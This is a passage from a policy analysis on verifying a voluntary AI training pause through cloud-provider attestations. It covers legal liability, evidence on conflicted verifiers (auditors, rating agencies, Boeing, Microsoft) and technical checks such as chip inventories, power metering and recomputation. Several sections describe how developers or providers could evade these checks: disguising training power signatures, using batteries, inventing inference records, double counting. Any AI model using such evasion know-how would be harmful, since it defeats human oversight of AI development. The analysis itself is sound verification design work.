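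The rival would then have to prove its loss, mainly the profits it might have earned if it had kept training. These are hard to estimate, and AWS's and Google's standard terms exclude lost profits. The terms also cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the rival's contract copied this language, a rival that bought nothing from the provider could have a cap of zero. Google's terms remove the limits for fraud, while AWS's remove the cap only where the law doesn't permit one. A contract that fixed the damages in advance would avoid arguments over lost profits if a court accepted the amount as a reasonable estimate and not a punishment.

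The provider might also try to pass the cost of a false statement to the developer. Under AWS's standard terms, customers must cover Amazon's losses when outsiders bring claims over the customers' use of its services. If OpenAI sued Amazon over a false statement about Anthropic's training, Amazon could ask Anthropic to pay. Courts often refuse to let a company shift the cost of its own fraud, but the attestation agreement should explicitly prohibit the provider from passing this cost to the developer.

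Finally, a rival that sued would have to explain in court why it had stopped training. If it said it had agreed to stop when Anthropic did, that explanation could be evidence of an antitrust violation.

Addressing the attestation to a federal agency would avoid some of these problems. It is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the US government on a matter within its authority, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone lost money. But they would have to prove intent, and some agency would need authority over the pause.

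### Whether the law makes providers report training

According to the law firm Blank Rome, a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require US cloud providers to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and the department could restrict certain foreign customers' access.

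Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the proposal defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, which the government could infer from a provider's willful blindness. An attestation agreement could borrow this definition to deter a provider from avoiding evidence of a breach.

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group representing companies that run internet infrastructure, asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. This would make compliance cheaper. Applied to a pause, though, it would defeat the purpose, since the provider would only be repeating the developer's word.

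The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers rested on two executive orders, one of which, Executive Order 14110, President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed, not enacted. Even a final version would have done little to help verify a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI, because the reporting duty concerned foreign customers and both companies are American.

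A government can already demand information from providers in some circumstances, and the standard AWS and Google terms allow disclosure when the law requires it. But the process can be slow. For the FTC study, the agency sent its orders in January 2024, received information until September and published its findings the following January, long after a six-week pause would have ended.

Felstead suggests that Congress could largely remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If the law also required providers to report training by domestic customers, providers would no longer need the developer's consent to report it.

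## How interested verifiers have performed elsewhere

If a provider's contract and the law both leave it free to report a breach, the reporting condition predicts what it would do, but that prediction is based partly on guesses. There is no public record of a cloud provider attesting to a training pause, so the best evidence comes from others who had to report on someone they had a reason to please: pollution auditors, credit rating agencies, engineers at Boeing and, in one case, a cloud provider investigating its own customer.

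### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence is a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the state regulator.

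On paper, the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of them made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings by making unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500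 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. The table gives the results for all pollutants together, based on Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

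| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned at random, paid from a fund and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was really a violation | 34% | 8% |

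The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. False reports of compliance fell from 28.8% of all readings to 5.4%, a drop of about 80%. Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance of a violation at 44%, and a clean report would have lowered it only to 34%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pauses, an honest provider's clean report left a 4.8% chance of a breach. If the provider hid breaches as often as the plant-hired auditors hid violations, the chance would be about 15%. At the reformed system's rate, it would be about 7%.

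Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported violations more often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

The plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or the loss of its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a plant slightly over the limit. Honest reporting therefore seems to have changed behavior mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to serious punishment. Under a voluntary pause,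 there might be no one to impose such punishment.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depended on each other, since a better-paid auditor who faced no rechecks could simply have kept the money, so there is no basis for expecting an 80% improvement from one reform alone. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

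A cloud provider differs from these auditors. The regulator could send any qualified auditor to any plant, but only Amazon has Amazon's telemetry. The colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, whereas anyone checking for a training run that ended last week would have to rely on records mostly kept by the provider. The auditors also had only a few hundred dollars per client at stake and owned no shares in the plants. Very little money was evidently enough to make their reports unreliable, but they also had much less to lose from a scandal than Amazon would.

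Some of the auditors were honest even when the plants paid them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same researchers, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the rechecks found, but the gap was statistically significant for only seven. More accurate firms also seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. Plants with accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. For the same reason, a developer that intended to keep its pause might want the strictest verifier it could find.

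### Credit ratings and the value of a reputation

Moody's and Standard & Poor's have much more to lose than a small audit firm. They rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, usually for a fee from the borrower, and their business depends on investors trusting the ratings. If a valuable reputation were enough to keep an interested verifier honest, their ratings should not depend on what a downgrade would cost the client.

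Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, and found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. For example, under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, which is 26% of the average chance. The agencies also took longer to make costly downgrades, and the bias was stronger for their more profitable clients.

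Clients hiding bad news from the agencies could have produced the same pattern. Herpfer and Maturana tested this by looking at companies hurt by a collapse in commodity prices, which nobody could have hidden, and still found the bias.

Government penalties don't seem to have reduced it. Moody's and S&P both reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement in the loan market afterwards, possibly because it is hard to prove that a downgrade should have come sooner. The agencies' chance of being caught (q in the reporting condition) may therefore have stayed low even though the penalty had become more credible.

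The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged higher interest margins where the agency's conflict was greater. Investors who bought the loans later, such as mutual funds, demanded much less compensation for the conflict. The banks were also more likely to sell the loans with the greatest conflicts. Similarly, a rival developer with its own technical staff might know how much to discount Amazon's word, while the public might simply believe it.

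*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined ownership instead of fees. Two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 9,550 new bonds. When a bond came from a company in which either shareholder had a large investment, Moody's rated it 0.467 notches higher relative to S&P, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-. When both agencies made the same downgrade to such a bond, Moody's made it 71 days later.

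The favorable treatment increased with the size of the shareholder's investment, and the same companies had not received it before Moody's became a listed company in 2000. Kedia and colleagues found little sign that Moody's treated these companies favorably because it knew more about them. The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017), found the same favoritism when it compared Moody's with Fitch, a third agency, but found only weak evidence that S&P favored its own parent company's large shareholders.

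Amazon's interest in Anthropic is more direct, because Amazon owns the shares itself, while Moody's favored companies that its shareholders had invested in. But half a notch is a small difference in judgment, and hiding a large training run would be a much more serious deception. The ratings evidence is probably most relevant to doubtful cases, such as whether a provider accepts a developer's explanation for a suspicious job. It also suggests that a provider might delay a bad report rather than suppress it, and a 71-day delay would be longer than a six-week pause.

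Other studies are more favorable to the agencies. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) used about 2,000 rating changes to examine how far bond prices had anticipated downgrades. They concluded that the agencies acted mainly to protect their reputations and that conflicts of interest had no important influence. Their study predates the financial crisis, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the later findings, because an agency could care about its reputation in most cases and still favor a client when a downgrade would be expensive.

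Researchers also disagree about what happened when the agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that after S&P made this change in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, which already charged borrowers. Ratings rose only for bonds from which S&P could expect higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, which looks like bias. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the better access to private information that agencies gained through contracts with borrowers. A provider with engineers working inside Anthropic might similarly know things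 that an independent auditor would miss, even if it were less willing to report them.

Reputation may also do more to keep ratings accurate than it would to keep attestations accurate. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which a rating agency has more reason to be accurate when market prices provide independent information about a borrower, because its mistakes are then easier to see. The paper cites evidence that ratings became less informative when mergers reduced the number of analysts following a company. A rating agency's mistakes can show up in bond prices and eventually in defaults. Nothing comparable would routinely expose a secret training run, so a provider could expect to keep its reputation for longer after a false attestation than an agency could after a bad rating.

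Competition doesn't always make verifiers more accurate either. Herpfer and Maturana cite a study which found that Moody's and S&P's ratings became less accurate as Fitch gained market share. A rating agency can compete by being more trustworthy or by being more lenient with the borrowers who choose it. Cloud providers compete for developers' business in much the same way, which weakens the earlier argument that competition would make them more honest.

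Raising the penalty for false statements can also make verifiers unwilling to issue any statement. Piccolo and Shapiro report that after a 2010 US law, the Dodd-Frank Act, exposed rating agencies to greater liability, the agencies withdrew their ratings from a class of securities. The market for those securities froze, and the regulator postponed the change indefinitely. The reporting condition assumes that the provider has already agreed to issue an attestation, but Amazon might decline to issue one if a false attestation could cost it $30 billion.

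### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The auditors and rating agencies were at least separate companies from those they assessed. Google would have no such separation from Google DeepMind if it confirmed a pause there. The nearest precedent is US aircraft certification, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. They check designs against safety rules on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries.

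Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

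The investigation found signs that Boeing's staff had been under pressure well before the first crash. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the inquiry, described an internal Boeing survey from November 2016 in a letter to other members of Congress. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on its delegated staff, both after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020.

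According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also documented several cases in which authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not take them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing officials told the FAA at least twice that the pilots' manual didn't need to mention MCAS because the software would operate only far outside normal flying conditions, but it activated within normal conditions on both fatal flights.

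The committee also criticized Boeing for withholding information about a condition that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to within four seconds, though it acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share the information. An attestation limited to a classifier's findings would likewise not require the verifier to disclose other relevant information.

FAA oversight of the delegated staff did not solve the problem. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (Axios, 2020).

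The reporting condition treats a provider as a single decision-maker that knows about the breach. At Boeing, at least some of the warnings stopped inside the company. The same could happen at Google if an engineer noticed a suspicious run at Google DeepMind and told a manager who did nothing. The executive who signed the attestation might then believe it was true.

Boeing also had a great deal to lose from a fatal crash. Such a crash is very hard to hide, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second one. But the people who kept quiet may have thought a crash unlikely, while the pressure on them was immediate. A large eventual penalty may therefore do less to encourage honesty than the reporting condition suggests.

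The committee was investigating a disaster, so its findings don't show how often authorized representatives reported problems that Boeing then fixed. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. The FAA replied that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Airline travel is very safe, and manufacturers' employees did some of the certification work behind that record.

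Confirming a pause should be easier than certifying an aircraft, because it mostly requires finding out whether a large training run took place, while certification requires many difficult judgments about what might go wrong. But Boeing's representatives had legal duties and a regulator they could approach directly, and Google's staff might have neither during a voluntary pause.

### Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli military

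Of these cases, Microsoft's 2025 investigation is the closest to a cloud provider's business. Employees and the press had raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI services to harm civilians in Gaza. In May, Microsoft acknowledged selling cloud and AI services to the military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). It had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service.

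Microsoft also said it could not see software running on customers' own servers or the work the ministry did with other cloud providers. A provider hosting part of a developer's computing would likewise be unable to see what the developer ran on its own servers or with other providers.

On August 6, The Guardian cited several people who said an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

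On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. The review was still under way, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

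Microsoft based this decision on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not read any of the ministry's data. This is encouraging for a pause, because a provider could investigate a developer in the same way, and a large training run should be easier to recognize from such records than the contents of a stored phone call would be. Microsoft also told the public something about how a customer had used its services, although Smith did not say whether the ministry had agreed to the disclosure.

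It is harder to explain why the first review missed the evidence. Microsoft probably had some of the relevant records in May. It may not have known where to look until The Guardian described a specific use, especially since the first review concentrated on harm to people in Gaza, or it may not have looked very hard at an important customer. The published statements fit both explanations, so we can't tell from this case whether Microsoft was unable to find the problem or unwilling to look hard for it. Smith credited The Guardian with drawing on outside sources who had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That supports the first explanation, but Microsoft had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

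In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a violation, and four months later it announced that it had found some. The reason for the change made little difference to anyone who had relied on the May statement. A cloud provider's report that it found no violations of a training pause could be wrong in the same way, even if everyone who prepared it was honest.

Microsoft acted against a government customer and publicly revised its earlier conclusion, which is evidence that it was willing to do so. But it acted after a detailed press report and months of complaints from employees. It also had no shares in the customer to protect, and a secret training run might not anger a provider's employees as much as mass surveillance did.

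Microsoft took 50 days to announce its decision, even with The Guardian's report to guide it. At that speed, an investigation that began on the first day of a six-week pause would finish about a week after the pause ended.

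## Evidence that does not rest on the provider's word

Microsoft changed its finding about the Israeli military only after The Guardian had obtained information from outside the company. Anyone testing a provider's attestation likewise needs evidence that the provider did not produce and cannot easily alter. Inspectors could collect some of this evidence now, but the rest depends on hardware that nobody has built yet.

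### Counting the chips

A chip inventory compares what manufacturers shipped with what is in the data centers. Inspectors match serial numbers, visit the buildings, count a random sample of racks and ask about any difference.

The comparison sets an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have used. Suppose shipping records show that a provider received 110,000 chips, but inspectors find only 100,000. At the speeds in the earlier example, the missing 10,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP between December 1 and January 15. They might also still be in boxes. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip sales, points out that delivered chips can take time to install.

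Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that physical inspections could begin immediately, with cameras to check that declared chips stayed in place. They thought tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%.

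Public sales figures are too rough for a chip inventory, so a checker would need manufacturers' confidential records. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers don't disclose exact sales for most chips, although Nvidia has disclosed more than the others. Good records can reveal that chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggested Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from Nvidia.

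Manufacturers may not be neutral, though. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments could influence companies to falsify records. In a voluntary pause, a financial motive seems more likely than government pressure, since Nvidia owns stock in Anthropic. Checking Nvidia's records against TSMC's would make falsification harder to hide.

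A complete inventory would also have to cover many smaller owners. Epoch AI estimates that companies and other owners outside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 29% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depend on moving chips into monitored facilities, which nobody could arrange for a six-week pause. Even a perfect inventory would show only where the chips are, and a verifier would still need evidence of what they are being used for.

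### Reading the electricity meter

An outside company, the utility, already records how much power most data centers use. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 busy chips draw 140 megawatts. If a site declared 100,000 chips but regularly drew 200 megawatts, its operator would need to explain the extra 60. An operator with its own generators on site could hide the difference, because the utility's meter would not register their output.

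Utility billing records can't distinguish training from inference, because they typically record consumption only every 15 minutes or so. An outsider would need to install much faster meters to find the rhythm of training. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the meters must average each reading over no more than half a second.

They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Mixing the training with other work did not hide it, even when the main run used only 20% of the power. The only effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step widely. In its strongest form, this hid training from up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs.

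The disguise also made training less efficient. A very small language model that Kimpson and colleagues trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. If the penalty were the same for frontier models, a secret run lasting all 46 days from December 1 to January 15 would achieve as much as 24 days of ordinary training.

A large battery might work better, because it could discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while they exchange results, keeping the load on the meter steady. An outsider could respond by putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the rhythm of the training. The provider would have to allow the second meter in its building.

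An alarm would still need investigating because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Amazon might also be training its own Nova model in the next room, so the meters would have to cover only the machines that the pausing developer rents.

Electricity use gives much clearer evidence if the developer switches its training cluster off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for governments that don't trust other forms of monitoring, and inspectors would confirm that the chips have no power. Switching the chips off would end any argument about what they were doing, but the developer couldn't use them for inference.

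### Signing the telemetry

A provider that keeps its own telemetry could edit it before sharing it. Hardware signatures would make such edits detectable. A protected part of each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign every reading, together with the time and a short code computed from the previous record. An outsider could check the signatures with the matching public key. If someone changed or deleted a record, the codes after it would no longer match.

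The signature proves that a record has not changed since the chip signed it, but not that the reading was accurate. Someone who extracted the key could also sign false records, a weakness that Scher and Thiergart identify in a similar scheme for proving a chip's location. A chip that nobody enrolled in the system would produce no records.

This check is not available yet. Kimpson and colleagues note that it would need tamper-resistant ways of reading the chip and trusted monitoring software, and neither exists. Baker and colleagues add that existing chips might have to be replaced if they proved insecure. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful. They thought that in under two years engineers could design and test a secure processor to fit beside each existing chip.

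*Beyond Training* (2026) rates a related check as "near-term", namely a signed proof that an inference job ran inside a chip's protected area. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, are rated as further off.

As a simpler measure, a provider could start sending an outsider a hash of its telemetry at the end of each day. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The outsider would learn nothing about the contents, but could later ask for the file and check that it matched the hash. This would stop the provider from secretly rewriting December's records in January after someone became suspicious, but not from recording false data in the first place.

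### Recomputing a sample of the inference

The developer's declaration of its inference is one of the weakest parts of compute accounting, because a developer could invent inference to explain chips it had really used for training. An outsider could test the declaration by rerunning some of the inference it lists.

Chips round the numbers they calculate, and the exact rounding depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. The results therefore contain traces of how they were computed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that ordinary processors can reproduce this rounding exactly. In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on Nvidia chips, the paper's program matched all 71 million intermediate values in one part of the model.

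For this check, the developer would keep the model's weights and a log of the chips, the software and the number of requests in each batch. It would also store a hash of one result from late in each calculation. The outsider would choose records at random, repeat the calculations and compare the hashes.

The number of samples needed depends on the share of false records, not on the total number of records. If a share p is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is:

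1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 samples, the outsider would have a 96% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records were false. If 5% were false, 59 samples would give a 95% chance. The outsider should make each record's chance of selection proportional to the amount of computing listed in it. Otherwise, a developer could hide a lot of training in a few false records that each cover a large amount of computing.

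Repeating the calculations takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 typical requests to a large model would take about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one chip in the earlier example could perform in under three hours. Reproducing the rounding on ordinary processors would be slower. Based on his figures, it would take at least 30 processors to handle that sample each day, and at least 2,750 for a sample ten times larger with much longer requests.

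The developer must submit each hash soon after doing the work, or it could train during the pause and produce the inference records afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would prevent this. It would sit on the cables into a data center and send hashes of all the traffic to the outsider, who could later check that the requests and answers in the developer's records had passed through at the time. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the complete design.

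Recomputation can't find work that the developer never declared. It would also confirm answers generated for reinforcement learning as genuine inference, even though they are used for training. The outsider could ask for the customer's bill for each sampled request to see how much of the inference was internal, but a pause might allow internal use, so internal inference alone might not be a violation.

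The main problem with recomputation is confidentiality. The outsider needs the exact weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and the text of customers' requests. The work would have to be done in a secure facility that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Comparing the providers' statements

A developer could train with one host while the others truthfully report a pause. To catch this, an outsider would collect statements from every host and add up the chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit for export controls, based on allocation logs, bills and usage records. It says cloud providers would probably have to share information with each other.

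The outsider could then compare the total with what the developer spent. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the hosts' statements accounted for only 90% of a bill that size, the missing $1 billion could have rented about 150,000 chips for the whole quarter, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. Some of the gap might be storage or networking, but it would be large enough to investigate. Quarterly accounts appear weeks after the quarter ends, so this check would often come too late to stop a breach.

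Double counting can hide a missing host. Suppose a developer uses 300,000 chips, and its known hosts report a total of 300,000. If one company owns 30,000 of those chips and a second resells them, both might count them. The total would look right even though another 30,000 chips were at an unreported host. Comparing serial numbers across the reports would reveal the error.

A developer could also declare the same inference to two providers. Each provider would think the work explained why its chips were busy, while one set of chips was available for training. The hashes used for recomputation would expose this, because the same records would appear twice.

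Small uncertainties can also add up across hosts. If five hosts each had the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example and left 5% of its computing unexplained, the unexplained computing would total 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, and each host could still truthfully say it was within its tolerance. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might combine sites with as few as 5,000 chips each into one large training run.

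None of this helps if nobody knows a host exists. Satellite pictures can reveal large new data centers independently of what companies publish, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues, but they don't show who rents the machines inside.

### Blind tests

An outside body could also test the provider by running training jobs on its machines without warning and recording whether it flags them. If the provider flags all of 29 such jobs, the outside body can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 10%. A provider that missed 10% of jobs would have only about a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of flagging all 29.

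Ruling out a lower miss rate takes more tests, as does allowing for a mistake. A provider that missed 2% of jobs would have a 44% chance of missing at least one of 29 test jobs, so many good providers would fail under a rule that allows no mistakes.

| Miss rate to reject at the 95% level | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
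| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the breaches that matter. Running the same easy job 29 times would show very little. The outside body should also run known inference jobs, because a provider that flagged every job would pass a test made up only of training jobs.

Kimpson's experiment shows that easy tests can be misleading. His detector set its alarm threshold from 340 short recordings of permitted work. When he added 18 recordings of training to that set, the detector missed all of the hardest hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. It would almost certainly have passed 29 tests with undisguised jobs. Whoever supplies the recordings can therefore make the detector miss hidden training, so an outsider should watch the provider or developer make them.

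An outside body could run blind tests without breaking the pause by using jobs that look like training but never improve a model. One of Kimpson's training runs discarded every change to the model's weights, and the detector still flagged it.

Passing the tests shows that the provider can recognize training, but it is evidence of honesty only if the provider can't tell a test from its partner's work. If the tests come from an unfamiliar account, Amazon could report every one and still leave a real training run by Anthropic unreported.

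The tests would therefore have to run in Anthropic's account, on the chips it normally uses, and at a realistic size. Some people at Anthropic would have to know about them and could warn Amazon, perhaps through engineers the companies share. If Amazon ignored suspicious jobs from Anthropic but could recognize 90% of the tests, it would have only a 4.7% chance of passing all 29. If it could recognize 95%, its chance would be 23%.

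Even if the tests were perfectly disguised, Anthropic could tell Amazon about one real breach in advance, and Amazon could hide it and report everything else, including the tests. Blind tests can catch a provider that routinely overlooks its partner's training, but not one that agrees to hide a particular job.

### What an investor-provider could still influence

An investor-provider may own the building, run the software and design the chips, and each role gives it some control over the evidence.

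| Check | As owner of the building | As designer of the chips | As operator of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Could keep inspectors out of some rooms | Could misstate how many chips it ordered | Could leave machines off its list |
| Electricity | Could add batteries or generators, or delay access to the meters | Little influence | Could change how jobs run if it also trains the model |
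| Signed telemetry | Could tamper with the chips | Could control the keys and the monitoring software | Could withhold records |
| Recomputation | Little influence | Could withhold details of how the chips round numbers | Could lose or alter logs before anyone hashes them |
| Comparing statements | Little influence | Little influence | Could misreport its own figures |
| Blind tests | Little influence | Little influence | Could recognize the tester's account |

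Inventories are especially hard to verify for chips that the provider designs itself. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center, it doesn't have to buy the finished chip from an independent seller, so there may be no sales record to check. TPUs provide around three-quarters of Google's computing, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, though it planned to revisit this because Broadcom was going to sell TPUs to customers such as Anthropic.

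An outsider could instead ask the companies that make TPUs for their records. Broadcom would not be a fully independent source, since it has agreed to accept notes from an Anthropic subsidiary in place of some rent. TSMC's production records would probably be better evidence.

Signed telemetry has a more basic weakness on these chips. If Google designed the chip, installed its key and wrote its monitoring software, a valid signature would prove only that a Google system had signed the record. Using chips from an independent designer would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden changes when the adversary is highly capable.

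Recomputation is possible in principle, but Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips. He expects the method to work on other hardware, and other researchers have already studied how AMD's chips round numbers. Someone would have to study rounding on TPUs and Trainium too, or repeat the work on chips rented from the provider being examined.

Power meters depend least on who designed the chip, because they measure its power use from outside. This makes them especially useful for checking Google DeepMind, whose parent company supplies its chips, buildings and software.

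### A minimum set of checks

Together, a chip inventory, independent power meters and recomputation of a random sample of the inference could expose a large breach without relying on the provider's telemetry. The inventory should include a comparison of all the hosts, and the outside body should test the meters with known training jobs.

The 100,000-chip cluster provides 4.6 million chip-days over 46 days. Suppose an outsider repeats a sample of the declared inference on the same type of chip, times it, and concludes that all the declared inference needed 3.9 million chip-days. Suppose also that power meter readings show idle machines account for another 500,000. That leaves 200,000 chip-days unexplained, enough for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual speed.

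A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 63% of the cluster for the whole period. The developer could hide a run that large only by reporting inference that never happened, which recomputation would expose, or by claiming that busy chips were idle, which the meters would expose. If it used chips elsewhere, the inventory should show them missing. The meters might also detect the regular pattern of the training directly.

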